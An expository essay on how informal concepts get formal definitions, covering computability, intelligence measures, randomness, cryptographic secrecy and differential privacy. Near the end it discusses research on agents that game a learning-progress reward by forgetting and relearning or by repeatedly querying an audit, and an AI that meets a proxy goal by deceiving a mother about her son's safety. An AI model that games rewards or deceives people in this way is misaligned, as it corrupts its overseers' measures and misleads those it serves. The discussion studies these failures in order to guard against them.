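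Several definitions of computability appeared within a few years. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene used lambda-definable functions, computed by repeatedly substituting expressions into one another. Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand used recursive functions, defined by equations that lead back to simpler cases. Alan Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

Adding 2 and 3 looks quite different in each formalism. In the lambda calculus, a number *n* is the operation of applying a function *n* times, so 2 + 3 applies the function three times and then twice more. The recursive definition uses the equations *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1, which reduce 2 + 3 to 2 + 0 and then add 1 three times. A Turing machine can start with two strokes, a blank and three strokes, then fill in the blank and erase the last stroke, leaving five strokes.

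Church and Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions of positive integers are exactly the recursive ones, and Turing proved that they are also exactly the functions his machines compute. Such proofs show that each system can simulate the other. A machine can carry out substitutions, for example, and equations can describe how a machine's tape changes from step to step. Later formalisms, including register machines and Markov algorithms, gave the same functions.

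This agreement did not convince everyone, because all the definitions might have left out the same kind of method. Gödel regarded Church's proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", though he had helped create one of the definitions in it. He seems to have accepted the proposal only after he saw Turing's definition. *Gödel, Turing and the Iconic/Performative Axis* (Kennedy, 2022) quotes a later verdict that Turing's computability is "intrinsically persuasive", lambda-definability is not, and general recursiveness hardly is.

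Turing analysed what a person does when computing by rote, which in 1936 was a job whose holders were called computers. He assumed that the person could work on a tape divided into squares instead of a sheet of paper. They can tell apart only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at once, change one square at a time, and move their attention only a limited distance at each step. Their next step depends only on the symbols in view and their state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. A finite table can therefore list what they would do in every situation, and a machine with that table can do the same work.

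The other direction is easier, because a person can follow any machine's table without insight. If Turing's assumptions are right, his definition covers exactly what a person can compute without insight. But the assumptions are about people, so no mathematical proof can establish them. Emil Post called Church's identification a working hypothesis and criticised him for presenting it as a definition, because this "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

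Wilfried Sieg later turned this kind of analysis into axioms. Szabo explains in *Human and Machine Computation* that Sieg's axioms describe a general notion that covers the various devices, and that everything the axioms cover is Turing computable. The axioms make the informal step easier to inspect. They don't make Church's thesis provable, as many scholars had hoped axioms would, because someone still has to judge whether they describe computation correctly.

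Gödel thought computability was unusual because, as he said in a 1946 lecture, it had given "an absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", one that does not depend on the choice of formalism. For provability, people had managed only definitions relative to a particular language or system. Anyone who trusts a formal system for arithmetic has good reason to accept that it is consistent, but by Gödel's own theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. They can add the statement that it is consistent as an axiom, but the larger system cannot prove its own consistency either. Definability has a similar problem. *Formalism Freeness* (Kennedy, 2013) gives the example of "the least undefinable ordinal" (ordinals extend the counting numbers into the infinite), a phrase that seems to define the ordinal it describes as undefinable.

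The same trick fails against Turing's definition of computability because some programs never finish. If we list all the computable functions as *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and define *g*(*n*) = *fₙ*(*n*) + 1, then *g* seems to be computable but differs from every function on the list. But if *g* is on the list at position *k*, its program runs forever on input *k*, so *g*(*k*) has no value and there is no contradiction. Gödel called this "a kind of miracle". He hoped that provability and definability could have absolute definitions too, but when he spoke, computability was his only example.

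### A law between separate measurements

Wentworth's example of force shows how people can come to trust a definition they did not derive from axioms. Suppose someone measures force by the stretch of a spring, and finds that a spring stretched by 10 centimetres accelerates a 1-kilogram cart at 2 metres per second squared. With the same stretch, one spring accelerates a 2-kilogram cart at 1 metre per second squared, and two springs side by side accelerate the 1-kilogram cart at 4 metres per second squared. If each spring pulls with 2 newtons, all three results fit the law that force equals mass times acceleration. The law also predicts that two springs will accelerate the 2-kilogram cart at 2 metres per second squared, which the experimenter can check.

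The law also helps them find where a measure stops working. If they stretch the spring until the metal deforms, the stretch no longer matches the acceleration, and they learn that stretch was a proxy for force. This check requires a separate way to measure each quantity, such as springs for force, a balance for mass, and rulers and clocks for acceleration. If they had defined force as mass times acceleration and had no other way to measure it, no experiment could have contradicted the law.

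In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth applies the same test to agency. He thinks researchers will know that they have defined intelligence, optimisation and world models correctly when the relations between them hold as expected. His example of a definition that may be wrong is the usual measure of a neural network's modularity, which treats the network as a graph and which he calls "sort of a hacky notion". If that is the wrong concept, he says, the definition will exclude some modular systems and include some that are not modular in an important way. A theorem about it will then need overly restrictive assumptions and deliver weak conclusions. Researchers can notice this while they are still doing the mathematics, long before anyone relies on the definition.

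Wentworth's examples of true names include temperature, heat, pressure, density, charge, current and basically anything else with standard units and measuring instruments. Finding one true name can help with finding another, as people found heat much easier to define once they had defined temperature. His mathematical examples include probability, continuity, causality and vectors, which people trust mainly because of proofs that relate them to other concepts, ideally with experiments as well. All the physical and mathematical examples were once vague intuitions, but a list of successes doesn't show how often attempts to define such intuitions succeed.

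### Requirements that people can reject

A proof that only one formula meets certain requirements doesn't justify using the formula unless people have reason to accept the requirements. The utility function in Wentworth's dialogue about apples has this problem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of the axioms is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

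People often lack complete preferences. Suppose Maria can't rank a career in teaching against one in music. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £100 a year for teaching would make her prefer teaching, but it doesn't. She prefers better-paid teaching to teaching at the original salary, and has no preference between either of them and music.

The usual argument for completeness is that without it, Maria can lose out by her own standards. She starts with the better-paid teaching job and swaps it for music, since she has no preference against doing so. For the same reason, she then swaps music for the ordinary teaching job, which she likes less than the job she started with. Alignment researchers use the name "coherence theorems" for results that supposedly show that any agent who avoids such losses must maximise expected utility. If this were right, it would be a reason to expect powerful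 AI systems to have utility functions.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems do not show this. Maria can follow the rule of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already given up. She then refuses the last swap and avoids the loss, and her preferences remain incomplete. The rule requires her to remember her earlier choices. Without a memory, she would be safe only if she refused one of the two swaps every time, and then she would behave as though she had ranked the careers. The argument for completeness is therefore much stronger for agents that can't take their history into account.

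Wentworth reached a related conclusion from financial markets. Nobody can reliably pump money out of an ideal market, so by the usual reading of the theorems it should have a utility function, but it doesn't. In his AXRP example, the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. They may now be willing to trade the shares one for one or two for one, depending on their earlier trades. If those trades left more of the wealth with people who like Apple, Apple's relative price will be higher. The theorems implicitly assume that preferences do not depend on history. Wentworth treats the market as a strong hint that the mathematics of ideal agents is wrong, and thinks researchers should change the theorems to fit markets.

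A requirement that is convincing in ordinary words can also have several formal versions. Korbel describes a long dispute over the Shore–Johnson axioms, which concern how to infer probabilities from partial information. One axiom is that it should not matter whether someone treats independent systems separately or together. The weaker version requires the predictions for each system to be the same either way, which allows a family of entropies that includes Rényi's and Tsallis's. The stronger version also requires the joint probabilities to be the products of the separate ones, which excludes much of that family. Pressé and collaborators defended the stronger version, and Tsallis questioned whether it suits strongly correlated systems. Korbel opposes imposing the stronger version when the available information is only about each system separately, because it adds the assumption that the systems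 are uncorrelated.

### An arbitrary choice inside the formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that starts from a reasonable informal idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's policy π earns an expected total reward *V*(π, μ) in each computable environment μ, and its intelligence is the weighted sum

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ).

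Here *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment μ, so simpler environments get more weight. But program length depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs.

Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 for always pressing a left button and another gives 1 for always pressing a right button. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the first environment is 1 bit long and the shortest for the second is 10 bits long. If we count only these two environments, an agent that always presses left scores 2⁻¹ = 0.5 and an agent that always presses right scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. On a machine where these lengths are swapped, the second agent is about 500 times as intelligent as the first by this measure.

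The choice of machine matters for the intelligence measure, even though changing it changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two machines. A difference of 9 bits is negligible for a text whose shortest program is a million bits long. In the intelligence measure, however, it changes an environment's weight by a factor of 512, and the environments with the shortest programs dominate the sum.

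Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable policy, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises this measure. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can give so much weight to environments that punish any departure from a particular policy that it follows that policy and never learns whether the punishment is real. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Using a standard machine would make scores comparable but would not make them right. Computability does not depend on the choice of machine, because a function computable on one universal machine is computable on all of them.

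### Agreement on more than one concept

Agreement between definitions is less reassuring if other reasonable definitions agree on something else. Mathematicians have found this with randomness, where the intended concept is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that looks like the result of tossing a fair coin. Richard von Mises proposed that half the terms should be 1s in the long run, both in the whole sequence and in any part that a gambler could select by a legitimate rule. Church later suggested counting the computable rules as legitimate. But Jean Ville had already shown in 1939 that for any countable set of rules, such as the computable ones, some sequence passes every test even though its proportion of 1s never drops below half, which would almost certainly not happen with a fair coin.

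Per Martin-Löf's 1966 definition of a random sequence fixed the problem by requiring the sequence to pass every statistical test in a certain computably describable class. Other people, working by different routes, arrived at definitions that pick out the same sequences. One requires that no program can compress any initial stretch of the sequence by more than a fixed number of bits. Another requires that no betting strategy of a certain class can win an unlimited amount. The history of computability looks very similar, since different definitions there also turned out to be equivalent.

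However, that class includes betting strategies that no gambler could follow, because a computer can only approximate their winnings from below, without ever knowing how close the approximation is. Claus Schnorr objected to this kind of idealisation. More sequences count as random if the gambler must be able to compute the strategy, and still more do if the winnings must also grow at a rate the gambler can compute. This last notion, Schnorr randomness, has its own equivalent definitions by tests, compression and betting. People therefore have to decide which gamblers a random sequence should defeat, because agreement among definitions does not settle it.

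### Whether agency is like computation

Agent foundations researchers hope for the kind of success that Turing had. Alex Altair argued in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the field studies a real phenomenon by almost entirely mathematical methods, so it is not quite mathematics or science. He compared it with early computer science. Computation doesn't depend on what a computer is made of, so once people had the right definition, they could make progress on important questions without checking their answers against the real world. They invented Turing-complete programming languages before they built Turing-complete computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they built quantum computers. Altair thinks researchers already have enough experience of agents and mainly need to understand what they know.

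One reader replied that computation may be unique in how neatly it can be formalised, and that the comparison assumes what Altair needs to show. The reader also thought that researchers could run plenty of experiments on humans and existing AI systems, for example to test how well either can be described as an agent. Another reader suggested that agency may be more like complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but must observe or simulate much of the behaviour. A third defended Altair's approach by pointing to concepts that came largely from thought, including Galileo's relativity, information theory and Turing machines. The first reader answered that scientists had refined such theories by testing them against observation.

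Altair had also written that Turing developed computability theory to build better computers. Readers pointed out that Turing was trying to solve Hilbert's problem and that his practical work came later. Altair said he hadn't been very confident of his version and welcomed the correction. It weakens the comparison with agent foundations, because Turing had a precise question that his definition had to answer and a familiar activity to analyse, people computing by rote. Agent foundations researchers have plenty of familiar agents to analyse, but Altair says they are "not totally sure which substrate independent thing it is" that they are studying.

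He also clarified that he did not mean to avoid all contact with reality. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched the world, and intended to look for concrete applications once he had a theory that made strong claims. After a little more than three years of work he did not yet have such a theory, and he would not have been surprised if it took a few more years.

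## Writing the adversary into the definition: secrecy and privacy

Secrecy has been easier to define than agency, partly because people can ask precisely what an eavesdropper could learn. A definition of secrecy can include the attacker by requiring that no attacker of a stated kind can learn anything, whatever method they use. This covers methods that nobody has invented yet, which a check against a list of known attacks could miss.

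The attacker in the definition has to be at least as strong as the real one. Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* therefore starts by assuming that the eavesdropper knows as much as possible. Auguste Kerckhoffs suggested in 1883 that the key is all anyone can hope to keep secret, so a good definition treats the cipher's design as public.

### Correlation and independence

In the radio example from *Why Agent Foundations?*, the engineers rely on zero correlation. An adversary defeats them with fourth-order statistics, which involve products of four measurements rather than two, as in correlation.

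A smaller example shows how zero correlation can fail to ensure secrecy. Suppose the internal signal *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks *Y* = *X*². The covariance of *X* and *Y* is the average of *XY* minus the product of their averages. Here *XY* = *X*³, which averages 0, and *X* also averages 0, so the covariance is 0. But an attacker who picks up *Y* learns whether *X* is 0, which raises their chance of guessing *X* correctly from one-third to two-thirds.

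The engineers could add a rule that *X*² must not correlate with *Y* either. This device would fail the new test, but another device might pass it and still leak through some other function of *X*. To cover every such test at once, they can require that no function of *X* correlates with any function of *Y*. It is enough to check functions that equal 1 for one particular value and 0 for all others. For these functions, zero covariance means that P(*X* = *x* and *Y* = *y*) equals P(*X* = *x*) × P(*Y* = *y*) for every pair of values, which is the definition of independence. Mutual information measures how far two variables are from independence:

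*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

In the example, an attacker starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty about *X*. After seeing *Y*, they have 1 bit left two-thirds of the time and none otherwise, which averages 0.667 bits. *Y* therefore leaks 0.918 bits about *X*, even though their correlation is zero.

If the mutual information is zero, every value of *X* is exactly as probable after the attacker sees *Y* as before, so no calculation on *Y* can improve their guess, however skilled they are.

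A small violation also does little harm. By Pinsker's inequality, a leak of *I* bits raises the chance of guessing *X* correctly by at most about √(0.35 *I*). For a millionth of a bit, the increase is at most 0.0006. Low correlation doesn't limit the harm in this way, since the attacker in the example doubled their success rate with a correlation of exactly zero. Engineers still have to measure how much a real device leaks, and mutual information is difficult to estimate from samples.

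Mutual information is also an average. A device that broadcasts its whole 256-bit key once in a million uses leaks only about 0.00026 bits per use. If a single broadcast would be a disaster, the definition also needs to limit the worst case.

### Perfect secrecy

Wentworth mentions that people found one-time pad encryption obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. The sender and receiver share a random key with as many bits as the message. The sender combines the message with the key bit by bit using xor, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The receiver xors the encrypted message with the same key to recover the original.

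The proof is short. Let the message *M* and the key *K* each have *n* bits, with every key equally likely and chosen independently of the message. A message *m* produces the ciphertext *c* only if the key is *m* xor *c*, so

P(*C* = *c* | *M* = *m*) = P(*K* = *m* xor *c*) = 2^(−*n*).

This probability is the same for every message. The ciphertext is therefore independent of the message, and their mutual information is zero.

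Shannon's 1949 definition of perfect secrecy requires that, for every ciphertext, the probability of each message after interception equals its probability before, whatever those earlier probabilities were. Suppose an eavesdropper is 90% sure that a one-bit reply will be "yes". They intercept a 0, which means "yes" under one key and "no" under the other. The two keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper is still 90% sure. Shannon argued that nothing weaker would match the intuitive idea of perfect secrecy, because if interception changed the enemy's probabilities in some situation, it might change what the enemy did.

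The definition also implies that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. Any ciphertext an eavesdropper might see has to be a possible encryption of every message, and each of those messages needs a different key, or the receiver couldn't tell them apart. To send a gigabyte of arbitrary data, the two sides must already share a gigabyte of key.

### What else the attacker has

A reader of Wentworth's essay rejected his claim that the radio leak is harmless if it has zero mutual information with the private key. The leak and the device's electricity use might each reveal nothing about the key separately but reveal it completely when combined.

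Let *A* and *B* be independent random bits, with *A* leaked by radio and *B* readable from the electricity meter, and let the key be *K* = *A* xor *B*.

| *A* (radio) | *B* (electricity) | *K* (key) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. Someone who knows only that *A* is 0 is left with one row for each value of *K*, so *I*(*K*; *A*) = 0. If they also know *B*, only one row remains, so *I*(*K*; *A* | *B*) = 1 bit, where the bar means "given what *B* reveals".

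The reader was right, and no amount of ingenuity applied to the radio signal alone would have exposed the mistake. The definition left out what else the attacker has. If *S* is the secret, *L* the leak and *Z* everything else in the attacker's possession, the requirement should be

*I*(*S*; *L* | *Z*) = 0.

The leak must add nothing to what the attacker can already work out. Engineers who control all the device's outputs can go further and require that *L* and *Z* together reveal nothing about *S*.

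Nobody can meet this requirement for every conceivable *Z*. Suppose the secret *S* and the leak *L* are independent random bits, and *Z* is *S* xor *L*. An attacker who knows *Z* learns nothing about the secret until they see the leak, at which point they can compute the secret exactly. The definition therefore has to state what *Z* may contain.

For the one-time pad, the condition is that the sender chooses the key independently of the message and *Z* taken together. Every ciphertext then has probability 2^(−*n*) whatever the message and whatever *Z* contains, so the earlier proof still works. The attacker may know who is writing, the subject and even most of the text, but must know nothing about the key. A sender who uses the same key twice reveals information about it. The xor of the two ciphertexts equals the xor of the two messages, because the key cancels out. Each ciphertext on its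 own perfectly hides its message, but the two together reveal every position at which the messages differ, and an attacker who knows one message can work out the other.

### Limiting the attacker's computing power

Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it, cannot provide perfect secrecy. An attacker with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message, with every possible random choice, until one matched the ciphertext. The ciphertext and the public key together determine the message, so the system hides nothing as measured by mutual information, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe.

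Early public-key systems relied on functions that were easy to compute but hard to reverse without the private key. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) set a stricter requirement, that an adversary should get no information at all about the message. Two years later, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) stated this more precisely. If someone can efficiently compute something about the message from the ciphertext, they must also be able to compute it efficiently without the ciphertext.

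They had two objections to the earlier approach. A function that is hard to reverse for most numbers might be easy to reverse for the numbers that encode English sentences. It might also reveal part of the message. One of their examples is the remainder when *g*^*x* is divided by a large prime *p*, for a suitable base *g*. There is no known efficient way to recover *x* in general, but it is easy to tell whether *x* is even by checking whether the remainder is a square in arithmetic modulo *p*. With *p* = 7 and *g* = 3, the even powers leave remainders 2, 4 and 1, which are the squares, and the odd powers leave 3, 6 and 5. A player who used such a function to deal cards by telephone might reveal the cards' colour.

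Hiding the secret bit more cleverly does not solve the problem. One suggestion was to put it at a random position in a 100-bit number, with the first 7 bits giving the position. But a function can be hard to reverse and still reveal those 7 bits and one of the other 93. An attacker would then find the secret bit one time in 93 and guess otherwise, for a success rate of about 50.5%. Requiring the function to be hard to reverse does not rule out this small advantage.

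Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security through guessing games. Someone picks a message at random from a distribution the attacker knows, and the attacker guesses some property of it. The notes *Semantic Security* give two typical examples, whether the last bit is 0 and whether there are twice as many 1s as 0s. If 70% of messages end in 0, an attacker who sees nothing can guess "0" and be right 70% of the time. In the game that is hardest to defend against, the attacker studies the encryption algorithm, chooses any property, and sees the ciphertext before guessing. The system has semantic security if this gives the attacker no noticeable advantage over guessing without the ciphertext.

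"Noticeable" means by more than 1/*Q*(*k*), where *Q* can be any polynomial and *k* is the system's security parameter, roughly the length of its keys. For each choice of *Q*, the smallest circuit that beats blind guessing by this margin must grow in size faster than any polynomial in *k*. The definition therefore covers every efficient attack, on every property and every distribution of messages.

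Their own scheme encrypts one bit at a time, using a public number *n* that is the product of two secret primes. To send a 0, the sender picks a random *x* and sends the remainder of *x*² modulo *n*. To send a 1, the sender multiplies *x*² by a fixed public number *y* before taking the remainder, with *y* chosen so that the result is never a square modulo *n*. With *n* = 21 and *y* = 5, a 0 can become 4 or 16, while a 1 can become 20 or 17. Someone who knows that 21 = 3 × 7 can divide by 3 and get a remainder of 1 for an encrypted 0 and 2 for an encrypted 1. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds apart without the factors.

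Encryption must be random because if each message had only one encryption, an attacker could encrypt "yes" and "no" with the public key and see which result matched the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any efficient attack on their scheme would give an efficient way to recognise squares modulo *n*. They assumed without proof that this is hard. The one-time pad needs no such assumption, but it needs a much longer key.

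They also proved that an encryption scheme is semantically secure if no efficient attacker can find two messages and tell their encryptions apart, which is often easier to check. Later work showed that the two conditions are equivalent, so this definition too has more than one argument in its favour.

The attacker in the 1984 definition only listens. An attacker who can also alter messages could reverse an encrypted vote without being able to read it, because multiplying by *y* turns an encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1 (as in 4 × 5 = 20) and an encrypted 1 into an encrypted 0. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns only what an eavesdropper learns. Cryptographers have since written stronger definitions for attackers who can change ciphertexts and get other ciphertexts decrypted.

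### Anonymous tables

Privacy in published statistics is harder to define than secrecy, because the publisher wants readers to learn something. A table with zero mutual information with the underlying records would be perfectly private but useless, so the definition has to separate what readers may learn from what they may not.

The oldest approach is to remove names. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees without names but with postcodes, birth dates and sexes. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the electoral roll for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which listed the same three details alongside names. Six people on the roll had the state governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode, so she could identify the governor's medical records.

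Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney responded in 1998 with k-anonymity. The publisher decides which details an outsider might use to identify someone, then makes them vaguer until each combination that appears is shared by at least *k* records. An exact birth date might become "aged 30 to 39". With *k* = 5, an attacker who knows all these details about Tom can't narrow him down to fewer than five records.

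But if all five records list cancer, the attacker learns that Tom has cancer without knowing which record is his. The attacker may also know something that rules out some of the records. For example, if three of the five describe complications of pregnancy, only the other two could be Tom's.

A repair from 2006, l-diversity, requires at least *l* different diagnoses in each group. But if 1% of the whole table has HIV and half of Tom's group does, an attacker's estimate of the chance that Tom has HIV still rises from 1% to 50%, even though the group contains two or more diagnoses. A further repair, t-closeness (2007), requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance *t* of the mix in the whole table. As *t* approaches 0, the table shows less about how illness varies with age or place, which may be what it was published to show.

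None of these rules accounts for what other people publish. Suppose Tom visits two hospitals. His group in the first hospital's table has flu, asthma and diabetes, and his group in the second has asthma, cancer and hepatitis. Each table looks safe on its own, but someone who knows about both visits can conclude that he has asthma. As with the radio and the electricity meter, the danger comes from combining two sources. Each repair blocked the latest known attack but left the attacker's other knowledge out of the definition.

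### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith took a different approach in 2006. Their definition, now known as differential privacy, applies to the procedure that produces the published result and not to the result itself. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

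P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

The probabilities come entirely from random noise that the procedure adds. The condition covers every *D*, so it holds whatever the other records contain and however much the attacker knows about them. It also covers every *S*, so it holds whatever pattern the attacker looks for in the output. A smaller ε means that one person's record has less influence on the output.

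Randomised response, a survey method Stanley Warner invented in 1965, is a simple example. Each person asked whether they have taken an illegal drug tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully; otherwise they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user therefore answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. Either answer is at most 3 times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

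Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 people have taken the drug. The researchers can expect 2,250 "yes" answers from them and 1,750 from the others, which is 40% of all answers. Doubling this and subtracting 50 percentage points gives 30%, the true share of people who have taken the drug. Chance typically moves this estimate by about 0.9 percentage points. If Tom's employer thought there was a 10% chance that he had taken the drug, a "yes" from him would raise this to 25%, and a "no" would reduce it to 3.6%.

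If people trust someone to hold the true answers, much less noise is enough. One person can change the count of drug users by at most 1, so the holder can publish the count plus noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. With ε = ln 3, as in the survey, the error averages about 0.9 people, whereas the typical error with randomised response is about 87.

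The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, as long as they don't know the noise, just as an eavesdropper must not know the key to a one-time pad. Let *S* be the outputs that would lead the attacker to conclude that Tom is a drug user. Changing Tom's record changes the probability of that conclusion by a factor of at most e^ε. If the attacker already knows everyone else's record, Bayes' rule also limits the change in their odds about Tom to the same factor.

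Later processing can't weaken the guarantee. Any conclusion someone calculates from the published result corresponds to some set of outputs, and the definition covers every set. A publisher therefore doesn't have to predict what people will do with the data, or what else will be available in twenty years.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee by a known amount. If two procedures with separate noise have parameters ε₁ and ε₂, their ratios multiply, so together they satisfy the definition with ε₁ + ε₂. If Tom answers the drug question ten times with fresh coins, ten "yes" answers multiply the employer's odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which turns a suspicion of 10% into near certainty. Publishers therefore set a total ε and stop answering questions once they have used it up.

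### What differential privacy does not promise

Tore Dalenius had asked for something stronger in 1977. He wanted nobody to be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't have learned without it. This is the natural counterpart of semantic security. Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this standard when attackers may have arbitrary side information. Suppose an attacker knows only that Tom is 5 centimetres taller than the average man in his town. If a survey publishes the average, the attacker learns Tom's height, even if Tom never took part. The problem is the same as in the xor example, but here the publisher can't remove the leak without withholding the result people wanted.

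Differential privacy avoids the problem by making a different comparison, between what happens if Tom's record is in the data and what happens if it is missing or different. It doesn't protect him from general facts. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that Tom smokes may raise his premium, but the study would have had the same effect without him. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the results will be accurate, that nobody will steal the original records, or that the software adds noise correctly.

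Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that this comparison can miss what people mean by privacy when records are correlated. For example, a disease might be so contagious that either all ten members of Tom's household have it or none do. If a publisher releases the number of cases using ε = 0.5, changing Tom's record alone changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.65. But an attacker who knows how the disease spreads compares ten cases with none, and the probability of an output can differ between those by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that nobody can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose.

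Defenders reply that removing Tom's record would hardly have helped him. The other nine records would still have allowed a factor of e^4.5, or about 90, so the attacker learned about Tom mainly from his family. Both sides have the mathematics right but disagree about the intended concept. If Tom is deciding whether to take part, he needs to know the effect of his own record. A household that wants to keep an infection secret needs protection as a unit, which the publisher can provide by treating the household as one record and adding ten times as much noise. The formula works for either choice, so the publisher needs other grounds for deciding between them.

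It doesn't determine ε either. The table shows how far an attacker who knows everyone else's record could raise a 1% suspicion about the remaining person.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

The US Census Bureau used a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 data that states use to draw electoral districts, under a slightly looser version of the definition. Taken literally, that allows a factor of about 330 million, which puts no meaningful limit on what an attacker could conclude about one person. But this is a worst case over all the published tables together, and real attackers may learn far less. Some users of the data complained that the noise already made figures for small areas unreliable. In 2019, Dwork and two colleagues proposed a public register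 in which organisations would disclose their values of ε. This would make the choices easier to compare, but people would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for accuracy.

### A reward that forgetting cannot inflate

The adversary can also be the system that a definition is meant to guide. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, preprint, June 2026) studies agents that earn a reward when they get better at predicting their experience. The reward is meant to track learning, but an agent might find a way to collect it without learning anything.

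Suppose an agent is rewarded only for reductions in its prediction error, or loss. Its loss goes from 1.0 to 0.5, back to 1.0 and down to 0.5 again. The agent receives 0.5 for each fall and nothing for the rise, a total of 1.0, though its loss is only 0.5 lower than at the start. It can gain another 50 by forgetting and relearning a hundred more times. The signed version of the reward also subtracts any rise in loss, so the rewards are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the total is 0.5.

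The signed total always equals the real improvement. If *E*ₜ is the loss after step *t*, the rewards are

(*E*₀ − *E*₁) + (*E*₁ − *E*₂) + … + (*E*_(T−1) − *E*_T) = *E*₀ − *E*_T.

Every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. This holds for any sequence of steps, including one that an agent chose to exploit the reward. The total reward is therefore bounded above if the loss has a lower limit.

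The guarantee holds only if the loss comes from a fixed set of test cases, the sealed audit, which the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect. If the agent is scored on data it selects, the terms of the sum no longer cancel, because they don't all measure the same loss. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, an agent's apparent progress on its own data was about 40 times its progress on the audit.

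A real audit also has a finite number of cases, so the loss it measures differs somewhat from the true loss. If the difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could become, the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long the agent trains, because only the errors at the start and end matter, as in Wentworth's bound. For a large neural network, however, Δ may be too big for the bound to be useful. One model that trained directly on a 24-case audit appeared to improve by 2.39 while its true loss rose by 1.50.

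Even an agent that sees only its scores can exploit a small audit if it can query it often enough. With 8,000 queries to an audit of 200 cases, an attacker inflated its apparent progress by 3.24, above the calculated limit of 1.64. The search had reached models for which the calculated Δ no longer held, so this doesn't refute the theorem. The inflation stayed below the limit when the audit used a fresh subsample of cases for each query, rounded the scores, or released a score only once.

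When the agent could choose between learnable puzzles and pure noise, an agent rewarded for large prediction errors spent 50% of its training on the noise, while the signed reward reduced this to 22%. Accuracy on the puzzles with the signed reward was 0.387, only slightly above the 0.376 of an agent that chose its training at random. Mittal and Gupta warn that their result is not a safety guarantee, because a sealed audit may still leave out things that the people deploying the system care about.

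## Defining concepts that refer to things in the world

Engineers who define secrecy can choose their own variables, such as a message, a key and a radio signal, but a definition of "tree", "person" or "wellbeing" has to pick out something that existed before the definition and that nobody observes directly. Someone who looks at a tree sees patches of green and brown. They infer that a tree is there, which explains the patches and helps them predict what they would see from the other side. The tree is a latent variable in their model of the world, something they don't observe that explains what they do observe. Wellbeing is also a latent variable, and people infer it from even less direct evidence, such as how a friend looks, sleeps and talks.

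Another mind may explain the same observations with different latent variables. Its ontology, the variables and categories it uses to describe the world, might contain cells and forests but no individual trees. A mind can also change its ontology. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Once they abandoned the idea, an instruction to keep phlogiston out of a room no longer had a clear meaning.

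### Caring about things nobody has observed

Wentworth described what this means for AI in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). In his example, an AI system tries to learn a person's preferences by showing them pictures from two possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the system already treats this as important enough to show, the person probably won't notice it and will rank the worlds about equally, though they would prefer the one without it. Their preference depends on whether the genocide is happening, which is a latent variable whose value the pictures don't reveal.

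Using the person's own estimate of the latent variable doesn't solve the problem. If a mother wants her son to be safe and the system's target is her belief that he is safe, the system can succeed by deceiving her. She cares whether he is actually safe, but she can describe his safety only in terms of her own model of the world.

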